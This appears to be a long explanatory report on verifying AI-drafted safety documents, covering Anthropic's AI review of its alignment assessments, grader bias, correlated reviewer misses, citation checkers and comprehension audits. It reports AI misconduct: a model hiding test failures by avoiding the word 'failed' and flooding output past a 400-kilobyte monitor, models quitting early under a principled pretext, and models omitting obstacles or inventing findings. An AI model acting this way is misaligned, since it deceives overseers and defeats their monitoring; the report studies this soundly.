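In the prompt, Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to compare the draft with the internal discussions and judge whether it contained "any material misrepresentations", left out important concerns or fell short in some other important way. Anthropic asked for high-level considerations, not "minor typos or mistakes". It ruled out disclosing competitively sensitive information, drawing undue attention to ways of misusing the model, and publishing claims that staff could not stand behind. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to be as transparent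 as possible within those limits, and asked for a short opinion that it could publish.

Mythos Preview called the draft a "broadly accurate and candid summary" and reported "no false statements and no evidence of bad-faith omission". It suggested three changes:

- The draft concluded that speculation about graders had not affected the model's outward behaviour. It could acknowledge more clearly that no evaluation specifically tested for "training-gaming", meaning behaviour aimed at doing well in training rather than at the task itself.
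- Staff had often discussed a pattern in which Opus 4.8 stopped work early and presented this as a principled limitation. Evidence from inside the model suggested some awareness that it was taking a shortcut. The draft could connect this evidence with the reports from early users.
- The authors should confirm that a claim about transcripts from late in training held for the version they were about to release.

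Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of training-gaming. The published card's summary of key findings still concludes that the trend "did not translate to more unwanted outward behavior", without the review's qualification. Readers can see the qualification because Anthropic printed the review after the summary rather than just using it.

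All three suggestions concern something missing or underemphasised. Fox and colleagues' AI reviewers were worst at noticing omissions, and access to Slack helps by giving the reviewer a second text to compare with the first. If the second engineer at the cold store could read every email about the plant, a message asking why nobody had run the ventilation test would expose the gap in the assessment, but the emails would not reveal a hazard that nobody had thought of.

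Mythos Preview's review therefore checks whether the assessment matches what Anthropic's staff believed. This is valuable because an outsider would find it very hard to discover that a company had left out its staff's private concerns. The review is weaker evidence that the staff were right.

### A review that repeated an earlier one

Mythos Preview had already reviewed the same section of the Opus 4.7 card. When Anthropic first ran the new review, the model found information about its earlier review in Slack and "defaulted to producing a very similar review rather than working from scratch". Anthropic then told it to avoid discussions of previous reviews and listed places where it might find them.

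If a reviewer copies its last verdict each time, four reviews in a row that call an assessment candid are closer to one piece of evidence than four. Inspectors can also repeat earlier verdicts when they start from last year's report. Anthropic deserves credit for noticing and publishing the problem, but its remedy relies on the model following an instruction. Blocking access to the earlier reviews would be more reliable.

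### Mistakes the review did not catch

One passage of the published alignment assessment contains inconsistent figures. It describes a test in which a model summarises a programming session that went partly wrong, and testers check whether the summary mentions the failures. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 left out important events 3.7% of the time, "down 5-fold from Mythos Preview", which did so 27.6% of the time. But 27.6% is about 7.5 times 3.7%, so at least one of the three figures seems to be wrong.

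The error does not change the conclusion that Opus 4.8 did much better. Mythos Preview may never have seen these numbers, because it read a near-final draft, and it had instructions not to look for minor mistakes. But software can easily find mistakes like this, and a second model instructed to redo every calculation would be a sensible addition to the high-level review.

Anthropic has corrected other details after publication. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it fixed some charts labeled with the wrong model's name and a misstated setting for one of Fable 5's best results. In the card for Mythos Preview, it revised its account of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research, to match the group's latest report. Nobody has shown that AI caused these errors, and publishing a dated list of corrections is good practice. The Australian employment department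 described Deloitte's changes in much less detail.

A more serious error came from outside Anthropic. Gray Swan, which tests AI systems for security weaknesses, had measured how often hidden instructions in files and web pages could take control of Anthropic's models. Some of its results were labeled "without thinking", meaning the model did not reason at length before acting. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a default setting had changed and that the models in those runs had been thinking. With thinking off and no extra protection, the reported share of successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 in programming tasks fell from 0.29% in the June card to 0.15% in September.

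The change is small and happens to favour the model. But the original report described a test that Gray Swan had not run, even though nobody meant to mislead. Comparing the draft with staff discussions would not have exposed the error if the staff had relied on the same label. Someone had to check the settings of the runs. These results were also outside the part of the card that Mythos Preview reviews.

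### Later system cards

Anthropic kept the review in its next system cards. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published on 30 June, includes nearly the same prompt and another favourable review from Mythos Preview. The model found no material misrepresentations but noted that the draft did not fully cover a pattern of taking shortcuts around approvals. It added that the prose conveyed fewer regressions than staff had listed for Sonnet 5, though a chart included them all. It also found the public wording "somewhat gentler" than the internal version in one place, but described this as within the authors' normal discretion.

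The published review is a revision that Mythos Preview wrote after a short conversation with a person about what the section was meant to cover. According to Anthropic's caption, the first version included a minor concern that the section did not mention two areas in which Sonnet 5 had become worse at responding to suicidal users, a subject Anthropic normally treats as outside this section. It also included an objection that the draft did not adequately discuss leaks of confidential information, but after looking further, Mythos Preview concluded that such leaks had not increased overall.

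Both changes may have been right, since human reviewers also misunderstand what a document is for. But Anthropic trains the reviewer, writes its instructions, discusses its objections with it and publishes the result. A human auditor who dropped objections after a private conversation with the client would face hard questions. The caption helps because it describes the objections, but printing both versions would let readers judge the change.

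Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 again has a section called "Claude's review of this assessment". It is less clear whether the November card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model with different safeguards, has one. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz goes through that card section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). His headings do not include such a review, but he writes that he concentrates on what is new, so Anthropic may have kept it.

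Anthropic kept using models as judges. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique of the Mythos 5.2 card, describes a procedure for detecting whether the model acts differently because it has recognised a test. An investigator with tools for examining the model's internals reviews each transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. Forty-three per cent of the transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The critic objects that Anthropic's wording makes it unclear what this figure means and that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour. If models behave better when they recognise a test, readers need that estimate to know how much to discount the good results.

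### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI's and Google's cards often give readers less information than Anthropic's. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz found OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" after reading two of Anthropic's. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, he describes Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro as a brief overview that mentions several tests without giving their results, and complains that Anthropic sometimes does this too.

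His comments are about length and missing results, so they don't show how much OpenAI or Google rely on AI for drafting, grading or review. They do suggest that comparing the three companies is difficult, because a developer that explains in detail how models graded its evidence gives critics more to object to than one that reports only a score. The same incentive discourages researchers from disclosing AI use in their papers. It would help if all developers used the same form, with separate questions about which models ran the tests, scored them, drafted the text and reviewed it, and a box for "none".

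### Whether Claude models favour each other

The obvious objection to Anthropic's method is that the model under test, the investigators, the graders and the reviewer are all Claude models, which probably learned from much of the same data. If Opus 4.8 shows a bad behavior that Opus 4.7 does not classify as a fault, Opus 4.7 will give it a good score. Anthropic acknowledges that a model that reasons like its grader may score well for reasons unrelated to following the constitution.

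In response, Anthropic cites a test of self-preference. The researchers took records of a weaker AI agent at work, some of which showed unacceptable actions such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. They attributed each record to either Claude or another company's model and asked the grader to score the agent's safety from 0 to 10. In some versions they also told the grader that it was Claude, and in some they let it reason before giving a score.

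Opus 4.7 showed a small but statistically significant preference for records labelled as Claude's, of up to 0.4 points out of 10. This is the relevant result for this assessment because Opus 4.7 screened the training transcripts and scored Opus 4.8 against the constitution. A bias of that size is unlikely to explain a large improvement, but it could matter when two models have close scores. Opus 4.8 showed no measurable preference, which is reassuring about using it to grade future models.

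A larger limitation is that the test covers favouritism but not shared blind spots. The researchers put false labels on records that a single weaker model had produced, so that the grader's ability to recognise its own work would not affect the result. But a grader could treat both labels identically and still miss the same kind of misconduct under each.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the company Andon Labs also tested Opus 4.8, so Anthropic has some evidence that doesn't come from its own models. The two investigator models generally agreed, and Anthropic found no case in which switching between them would have reversed a significant result. This comparison rules out a quirk of one investigator, but it is weak evidence against errors they share, because both are Claude models.

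### How correlated errors weaken a second review

The cost of shared blind spots can be calculated. Suppose the first reviewer misses a fraction *p*₁ of errors and the second misses *p*₂. If their misses are independent, both miss a fraction *p*₁*p*₂. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that reviewers with equal miss rates always miss the same errors, then:

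P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the result for independent reviewers. The second is the covariance, which measures how much more often the two reviewers fail together than they would by chance.

If each reviewer misses 10% of errors, the first term is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09. If the misses are independent, 1% of errors get past both reviewers. At a correlation of 0.6, the share that gets past both is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064, or 6.4%. Out of 1,000 errors, the first reviewer misses 100. An independent second reviewer would catch 90 of those, and a correlated one would catch 36.

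A weaker reviewer can therefore be the better choice. Suppose the second reviewer misses 30% of errors, but its misses have a correlation of only 0.1 with the first reviewer's. The formula gives about 4.4% of errors missed by both, compared with 6.4% when the second reviewer misses only 10% but tends to miss the same ones as the first. This gives a developer a reason to use another company's model, or a person with a different background, even if its own newest model scores higher on tests of reviewing. The developer would also have to consider confidentiality, since few companies would let a rival's model read their internal messages.

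The formula requires a value for ρ, which the self-preference test does not supply. A developer could estimate ρ by planting errors and counting how many both models miss. If each model missed 20 of 200 planted errors and their misses were independent, both would be expected to miss about two of the same errors. If they missed 11 of the same errors, the correlation would be 0.5. This estimate would apply only to errors like the planted ones, and the most important errors that the models miss may be ones nobody thinks to plant.

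### Obstacles that models fail to mention

When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, it reported that the models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

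An omission of this kind is especially harmful in a safety document. If a model summarising the cold store's maintenance records mentions that three files would not open, the adviser can quickly get them. If it doesn't, neither the adviser nor any later reader has a reason to look for them. A newer model can be safer in most respects and still be worse at reporting such problems. The fix in Codex may not help a company that uses the model through other software that lacks those instructions.

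The trend differs between developers. Anthropic's test of programming summaries measures much the same fault, and Opus 4.8 left out important events far less often than earlier models. Anthropic cautions that the test used fairly short, prewritten sessions, while the problem mostly appears in longer work. Mythos Preview, which reviewed the alignment assessment, had the 27.6% omission rate. Summarising a failed programming session is a different task from reviewing a report, so this figure is not its miss rate as a reviewer, but it is a good reason to measure that rate before relying on the model's reviews.

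A model can also hide an obstacle from an AI reviewer. Anthropic describes one case in which a model checked the last 400 kilobytes of Opus 4.8's transcript and told it to keep working if tests were failing. Opus 4.8 read the script behind these messages and decided that the reviewer was wrong. It then planned and carried out a strategy of avoiding the word "failed" and producing enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the reviewer's view. Anthropic classes such behaviour as very rare. It found the case through automated AI monitoring of internal use, which did not depend on the same 400 kilobytes.

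### METR's review of a risk report

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report where Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

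Part of the evidence was an internal survey about use of the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and noted from its own earlier research that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. It also objected that the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

METR also found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". This error treats missing information as evidence of safety, and in a small survey a single answer can matter. The cold store adviser would make the same mistake by listing an untested valve as having passed.

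METR would probably have disagreed with the original report's conclusion if it had seen no other evidence. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the release of Opus 4.6, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A report can therefore reach the right conclusion without justifying it, and the same method could give false reassurance about the next model.

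METR and Mythos Preview reviewed different documents, so their success rates aren't comparable. Their tasks also differed: Mythos Preview mainly had to check whether the draft reflected Anthropic's own findings and concerns, while METR checked whether the evidence supported the conclusion. If nobody at Anthropic had worried about the survey's framing, the internal discussions would have contained no such concern for the draft to omit. An AI reviewer could also check whether the evidence supported the conclusion, and it might well have caught the missing answer if it had the survey responses.

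METR also handled revisions differently. After Anthropic proposed changes to the report, METR published both the original and an updated version, recommended that readers use the original, and explained the differences in an appendix. METR is not completely independent, because it depends on Anthropic for access to non-public material. But readers can see what METR thought before Anthropic responded, which they cannot fully do with the AI review of the Sonnet 5 assessment.

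### Language models as reviewers of safety cases

Other industries have the same problem of volume. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) cites an air traffic control safety case that may run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. The people who review such cases often know the system less well than its builders do and have to extract the argument from the text, so they may check only the presentation. This is an argument for using AI help even if it is imperfect, because human review may otherwise be superficial.

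The researchers tested four models on safety cases and similar assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. The cases used Goal Structuring Notation, which sets out an argument as a tree. For the cold store, the top of the tree would be the claim that the plant is safe to start up. Narrower claims about leaks, ventilation and alarms would sit below it, and the evidence, such as a gas detector test, would be at the bottom. The researchers turned established review criteria into formal rules and prompted each model to apply them, describe any problems and suggest solutions.

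DeepSeek-R1 performed best, ahead of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All four found and described some real problems, but sometimes invented things or gave advice too general to be useful. Yu and colleagues concluded that models could assist human reviewers but not yet replace them. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the study is a poor guide to how often current models make these mistakes.

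The researchers' scoring method is likely to remain a problem with newer models. They rated how coherent, useful and informative each review was, but a review can do well on all three and still miss the most dangerous flaw. These scores therefore cannot provide the miss rate that the formula for two reviewers requires. Measuring the miss rate would require planting known flaws in safety cases and counting how many each model found.

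Such a test should include different kinds of flaws. A claim with no evidence is visible in the tree, and a model can check thousands of branches without a drop in consistency. A gas detector test done on the wrong detector looks sound in the tree, and the reviewer can find the problem only by opening the test record. A missing branch about ammonia drifting towards the staff entrance is even harder to find, because it would appear in neither the tree nor the records. Models could now take over much of the first kind of checking and, if they have the documents, some of the second. That would leave human reviewers more time to visit the site and look for what is missing.

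## Methods for disclosing and checking AI-drafted content

A disclosure is most useful when it shows the reader what still needs checking. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) reviewed the policies of 11 major publishers. These publishers commonly ask for the tool and its version, the parts of the work that AI helped with, and the kind of help it gave. A safety-relevant document should also state who checked what, and what nobody checked. Inspectors most need to know what nobody checked, but companies also have the most reason to leave that out.

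The disclosure should include the dates the model was used, because the service behind a model's name can change. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested models as citation checkers and found that Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of real references in May and 15.4% in September.

Researchers' disclosures of AI use often don't match what readers want to know. In Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey of 109 computer scientists, 71% wanted authors to accept responsibility for the content and 62% wanted an account of human oversight, while fewer than half wanted the model's name. Only 23% of the ICLR statements and 2% of the EMNLP statements accepted responsibility, and almost half of the ICLR statements listed tasks that AI had not done. The model's name is still worth including in a safety document, because an investigator may need to find every assessment written with help from a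 faulty model.

People are also bad at remembering what AI did. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants, a week after working with AI, often confused their own ideas and sentences with the model's. A form can prompt them. When 31 academics used the researchers' form, DAISY, their disclosure statements were more complete and an average of 127 characters longer, though a complete statement can still be wrong. Recording AI use as it happens would be more reliable. One academic who helped design the form objected that disclosure should remain a "trust space", but this objection is weaker for a company that already has to keep maintenance records.

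### Labels from an audit of mathematical proofs

In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten mathematical results with proofs by an internal model. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 reviews of those proofs and defined three labels for how a review came about:

- **H**: a person wrote the review and disclosed no material help from generative AI.
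- **HA**: a person wrote the review and disclosed material AI help.
- **AH**: AI produced or led the analysis, and a human reviewer independently checked it, adopted it and took responsibility for it.

If the records don't show which label fits, the review stays unclassified, so a review isn't labeled H just because it doesn't mention AI. The AH label is the most useful for safety documents because it requires a check. Purolea's AI-drafted procedures, which nobody reviewed, would not qualify for any of the three labels. HA is less informative because it applies whether a model suggested one objection or most of them.

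The audit also uses the category "verification incomplete" when the reviewer did not check deeply enough to judge either way. This is separate from its categories for confirmed errors, unresolved gaps and missing steps that a reader could fill in. Risk assessments could also use "verification incomplete", because the word "reviewed" usually doesn't show when a check was too shallow to support a judgment.

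Sienicki and Sienicki recommend that future reviews record the exact version examined, the scope of the checking, and any material AI use. Their own notice, "Generative AI assisted the organization, writing, checking, and revision of this article", doesn't name any tool or say which checks AI helped with. Kim and colleagues' statement is better because it names the models that generated some of the fake references in their test, lists the other tasks AI helped with, and says that the researchers recalculated the reported numbers from their released results.

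### Two disclosures for the cold store

A poor disclosure for the ammonia risk assessment might read:

> We used AI tools to help prepare this assessment. A competent person has reviewed all content, and we take full responsibility for it.

A good one might read:

> We used GPT-6.2 Astra on 1–3 December 2026 to summarise 40 maintenance records from the sister plant and to draft sections 3–6, including the hazard list. We did not use AI for the site visit or the gas detector tests. R. Okell, second engineer, listed the main hazards on site before reading the draft, and then added one that the draft lacked, ammonia drifting towards the staff entrance. Okell also compared every figure in section 5 with the valve manufacturer's data sheet and read 15 of the 40 records in full. Nobody has read the other 25 records or checked the accident statistics in section 4 against their source. We have kept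 the model's first draft, its log and Okell's list.

The poor version could accompany a careful assessment or a careless one. With the good version, the inspector knows to ask for the 25 unread records and to be wary of section 4. False statements in the good version are also easier to expose, because the inspector can ask to see Okell's list, whereas "a competent person has reviewed all content" is almost impossible to disprove. Writing the good version may even improve the assessment, because a site director who has to sign below "Nobody has read the other 25 records" may well ask someone to read them.

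### Automated citation lookup

The check that takes the least work is to run software that extracts each reference's title, authors and year, searches publication databases, and flags anything that doesn't match. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five such tools on 104 references that they had checked by hand. Of these, 71 were sound and 33 were invented or had faults such as wrong authors.

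| Tool | Problems caught, out of 33 | Sound references wrongly flagged, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The two tools that caught the most problems also flagged about half of the sound references. Badalova and Mayr attribute the tools' mistakes to errors in extracting references from PDFs, incomplete records and gaps in the databases.

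False alarms matter more when few references are false. Kim and colleagues take 2% as a realistic rate, or 20 false references in a list of 1,000. In their main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 91.6% of false references and wrongly flagged 16.1% of real ones. In such a list, it would flag about 18 false references and 158 real ones, so only about one flag in ten would be correct. Letting a model search databases increased the false alarms, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as it found one database without it.

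Kim and colleagues had more success with a rule-based program that settled the clear cases and passed only the doubtful ones to a model. This method caught 99% of false references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of real ones. They warn that these figures are probably a best case, because they developed the program alongside the test.

A high catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a program that flagged every citation would catch all the fake ones. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that a tool flagged 94 of 100 confirmed fake citations from a leading AI conference. The test included no real citations, so it did not measure false alarms.

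Lookup tools check whether a source exists and whether its details are right, but not whether it supports the claim. The tools in these tests search scholarly databases, which don't contain valve data sheets or a company's maintenance records. The cold store company would need a numbered index of its own documents before software could check references to them in the same way.

### Comparing each claim with its source

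To find misrepresented sources, someone has to open every cited source and look for the passage that supports the claim. At five minutes per reference, a list of 141 would take nearly 12 hours. A model can do a first pass, but a person should check anything it flags and every claim that affects safety.

The checker should use the original document. In one review of OpenAI's proofs, the software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. Sienicki and Sienicki record that the reviewers reported what looked like a serious error in the formula, then withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page. Text extraction could also drop the minus sign from a valve's minimum temperature.

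Checking claims against their sources does not catch omissions, even when every claim matches. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a study in which AI-written clinical summaries had hallucinations in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%, and points out that a summary containing only statements from its source can still reverse the source's meaning. For example, a summary could accurately quote "the valve passed its pressure test in March" but leave out a failure in June described later in the same record.

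### How many references to check

Checking a random sample takes much less time. Suppose that 14 of the 141 references are false. The first reference drawn has a 127/141 chance of being sound. If it is, the second has a 126/140 chance, and so on. Multiplying the first ten fractions gives a 0.34 chance that all ten references are sound, so a sample of ten has about a 66% chance of including at least one false reference. A sample of 20 has about a 90% chance. Deloitte could have run this check on the reference list of its Australian report before delivering it.

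For a long list in which a fraction *p* of references is false, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one is approximately:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5% of the references in a list are false, checking 59 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false reference. This number hardly depends on the length of the list, so 59 checks would be enough for 1,000 references or 10,000. If the sample includes a false reference, it is sensible to check the whole list, because the process that produced that one has probably produced others.

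False references can remain even when a sample contains none. If 2% of the references are false, 59 checks will miss all the false ones about 30% of the time. If one of the 141 is false, a sample of 20 has a 14% chance of including it. Sampling works well for exposing a careless process but often misses a single dangerous error, so someone should check every reference that supports a safety limit and sample only the rest.

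Reviewers can check references by sampling because references form a list and each one is either right or wrong. They cannot sample missing hazards, because those are not on any list. Williams (2026) similarly argues in *From Process to Evidence* that nothing in a draft court filing points to the precedent it left out, and that the only way to find it is to redo the research.

Sampling the evidence instead of the draft can solve part of the problem. The second engineer could draw ten of the forty maintenance records and check whether the assessment reflects them. But if one record describes a failed valve test, a sample of ten has only a 25% chance of including it, so it would be better to read all forty. Even reading all forty can't reveal a hazard that appears in none of them.

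### Re-running analyses

Recalculating results from the original data catches errors that a citation check would miss, such as the wrong totals in Deloitte's Perth appendix or the missing survey answer that Anthropic counted as a "no". Recalculating may take minutes for a spreadsheet but days for a simulation of an ammonia leak.

A recalculation checks only the steps that someone redid. One reviewer of OpenAI's proofs independently recovered a central constant, about 0.6044, but said they were not claiming to have rederived every estimate leading up to it. Redoing the cold store's leak calculation would catch an arithmetic error, but the new result would still be wrong if both calculations wrongly assumed that the gas rises.

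Steps done by a language model are harder to repeat. Kim and colleagues warn that others can't exactly reproduce their model results, because most of the model names they used don't refer to a fixed version. If a model rated the hazards, the company should save the output, because it may not be able to generate the same output again.

### Drafts and logs

Drafts and logs are easy to keep but take time to read. California requires police to keep the first AI draft of a report, and comparing it with the signed version shows what the signer changed.

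A log can expose false claims of review and also measure how much checking took place. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI reviewer checks a short financial brief and can look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Nine lookups cover every line, so a reviewer that approves the brief after four has left some figures unchecked. But nine lookups don't prove that the review was good, because a reviewer can open a line and still miss the error. A person can also open forty records in two minutes without reading them properly, so the log should include times.

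### Planted errors

Planting known errors in a document shows whether its reviewers notice them. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The first set of errors was too easy to find, so he made the test harder by deleting important passages as well as altering text. In one paper, he removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

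The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. Running the same model three times found no more errors, but adding different systems helped a lot, which is consistent with the formula for correlated reviewer errors. GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per paper. The specialist tool Refine.ink cost about $50 per paper and caught 57 errors, including some that the other systems missed.

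Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to catch its 71 errors, and nobody checked whether the other comments described real flaws. Reviewers can invent flaws. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) reports that a model asked to find planted absurdities in more documents than it could process made up plausible ones of its own. A fair test should therefore include some sound documents and count false findings against the reviewer.

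The same method works for human reviewers, but a small test gives only a rough estimate. If an engineer catches eight of ten planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 44% to 97%. If they catch 80 of 100, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%. A company could reach 100 planted errors by combining results from several reviewers over a year, though this would measure the review process and not any one person.

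Planting errors in a live risk assessment to test reviewers is dangerous because one might be left in. Using copies of old assessments is safer, and they can be mixed in with real work so that reviewers can't tell which is which. If a company uses a live document, someone other than the reviewer should keep a list of the planted errors and confirm that they have all been removed before anyone signs.

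### Deriving the hazards again

The most labor-intensive check is to have someone identify the hazards without seeing the draft. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes software that requires reviewers to finish their own evaluation before they can see the AI's, then shows the two side by side.

The comparison can also give a rough estimate of how many hazards are missing from both lists. Suppose the engineer lists 20 hazards, the AI draft lists 25, and 16 appear on both. The engineer found 16 of the draft's 25 hazards, or 64%. If the engineer found the same share of all hazards, the total is 20 divided by 0.64, or about 31. Together the lists contain 29 different hazards, so about two are probably missing from both. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from repeated captures.

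The estimate assumes that the two lists are independent. If the engineer and the model both tend to list the obvious hazards, the overlap will be large and the estimate will be too low. The estimate is therefore more reliable when it indicates missing hazards than when it indicates none.

### Comprehension audits

All these checks cover the document or the work behind it. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, in which auditors examine whether the people responsible for the work understand it. The proposal is for companies developing the most advanced AI, where models now write most of the new code and an engineer can approve a working change without knowing how it works.

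Auditors embedded in the company choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and study the code, results and records before telling the team. They then call a meeting at short notice, lasting perhaps 90 minutes, and question the team as in an oral examination for a doctorate. Team members can use AI to find and display files but not to analyse them or compose answers. At least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work.

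The team needs a thorough understanding of the design, how the software behaves and the process they followed, but only good familiarity with the findings and the analysis of results. They don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry fully can.

The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement, or a failure. After a failure, the team must pause development of that work and the release of anything that depends on it until it fixes the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit can lose its authority to release systems and be forced to withdraw earlier releases. The team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. Individuals should not face discipline, so that they have less reason to bluff.

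The paper includes a fictional example, drafted by Claude and edited by the researchers, of what such an audit might find. A team has built software that runs many experiments and promotes the best result. The team leader explains the design well and says that the ranking excludes experiments that stop early. When the auditor asks to see where this happens, a colleague finds that the software fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed experiments. An unfinished experiment could therefore win, and nobody knows whether one has. The team fails the audit, although colleagues had reviewed every change and all automated tests had passed.

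In a second example, an engineer can't explain a strange result and has analysed it badly, but knows this and can discuss it. The engineer's team passes the audit, with recommendations, so a comprehension audit doesn't replace checks on whether the work is right.

### The evidence on falling code review

Bodkin and colleagues examined changes to 2,135 open-source AI projects to find out whether human review is keeping up. In early 2024, human reviewers made 3.96 comments per 1,000 lines on the changes they reviewed. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 1.82 (46% of the earlier rate) for changes with no detected AI use and 1.44 (36%) for changes with detected AI use.

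For work without detected AI use, the share of changes that received any human review stayed at around 80%. The monthly figures imply that most of the fall in comments per line came from larger changes. The average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, while comments per change fell from about 1.4 to 1.1.

The decline in review comments is a warning sign, but it doesn't measure understanding. Reviewers may have fewer comments because the code is cleaner, or because an AI reviewer has pointed out the small mistakes. Open-source projects may also differ from the companies the proposal is meant for. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline "suggestive of reduced attention", which seems about right.

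### Cost, cramming and work nobody understands

Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22 audits, which would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if 10% of the work would fail. They estimate that the pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or roughly 45 and seven hours per audit, excluding initial training and setting up access. A large AI developer could easily support a pilot of this size, but the cold store company could not. In a quicker version for the cold store, the inspector could spend an hour asking the safety adviser why the assessment rates each serious hazard as it does.

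Staff could cram before the meeting. Short notice and follow-up questions make this harder, but an intelligent engineer can learn a lot in two days. The auditors are supposed to judge what the team understood when it approved the work, and it will often be hard to tell when an engineer learned something. Cramming would at least leave the company with someone who understands the system, but it would hide how much other work nobody had studied. A pilot could measure the problem by giving engineers two days to study a project they had never worked on and seeing how many the auditors passed.

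The hardest case is useful work that no person can understand. The exemption for models' inner workings covers only what people don't understand about them today. If AI begins to produce designs that experts can't understand, strict audits would block them, including any that were safer than the human alternative. Bodkin and colleagues accept this drawback, arguing that people should stay in control until there is a strong safety case for giving up that control. Competing companies will find the drawback harder to accept as the blocked work becomes more valuable.

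People can trust a mathematical proof without following it if software checks every step. OpenAI's model translated its proofs into Lean, a language that makes this possible, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the published theorem. AI developers could similarly allow an opaque component if the team understood what it had to do, how they had tested it and what would happen if it failed. That would work for a component with a precise specification, but nobody can write a complete specification of a plant's safety.

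Nobody has tried a comprehension audit yet. Bodkin and colleagues admit that if a pilot found no gaps, they couldn't tell whether the staff understood their work or the audits were too weak to find any gaps.

### Matching the checks to the stakes

Applying every check to every page would take more work than AI saves. Under the American Bar Association's ethics opinion on generative AI, which Williams discusses, how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task, and earlier testing can justify checking less. Williams objects that the evidence needed to decide how much to check doesn't exist. Studies have measured how often particular legal tools fail, but not how serious the failures are or how likely someone is to catch them. New York's guidance nevertheless leaves legal aid programmes to track their own error rates.

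Mohapatra and Pruthi propose using their survey ratings to set disclosure duties by task. Disclosure would be mandatory for generating artificial data or proposing hypotheses, recommended for drafting or coding, and optional for editing or formatting references. These tiers reflect what readers expect but are a poor guide to risk, as Deloitte's reference list showed.

Disclosure and checking duties should depend on how much harm an error could do and how likely someone is to notice it in time. In the cold store assessment, automated lookup and a sample would be enough for the background references. Someone should compare every pressure limit with its data sheet, because a wrong one could burst a pipe. The hazard list and emergency measures need independent derivation and a saved draft, since errors there could kill someone and may stay hidden until a leak. The regulator should classify the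 sections, because a company in a hurry would be tempted to label everything as background.

### Disclosures that nobody reads

Even a detailed disclosure can become boilerplate. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement in 95 unrelated papers, and it was one of the more complete ones, with everything their survey respondents had asked for. The standard template they recommend could make copying easier, and so could a form like DAISY that turns a few ticked boxes into finished prose.

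The best protection is to ask for details that differ every time, such as which records a named person read and what they changed. Placing each notice beside the section it concerns, rather than at the end of the document, would also make an inspector more likely to see it while deciding what to check.

Companies will take more care if someone occasionally tests whether their disclosures are true. A regulator could pick one assessment in ten at random and ask for the log, the first draft and the reviewer's own hazard list. A company that copied the same false disclosure into 30 assessments would have a 96% chance of at least one being picked.
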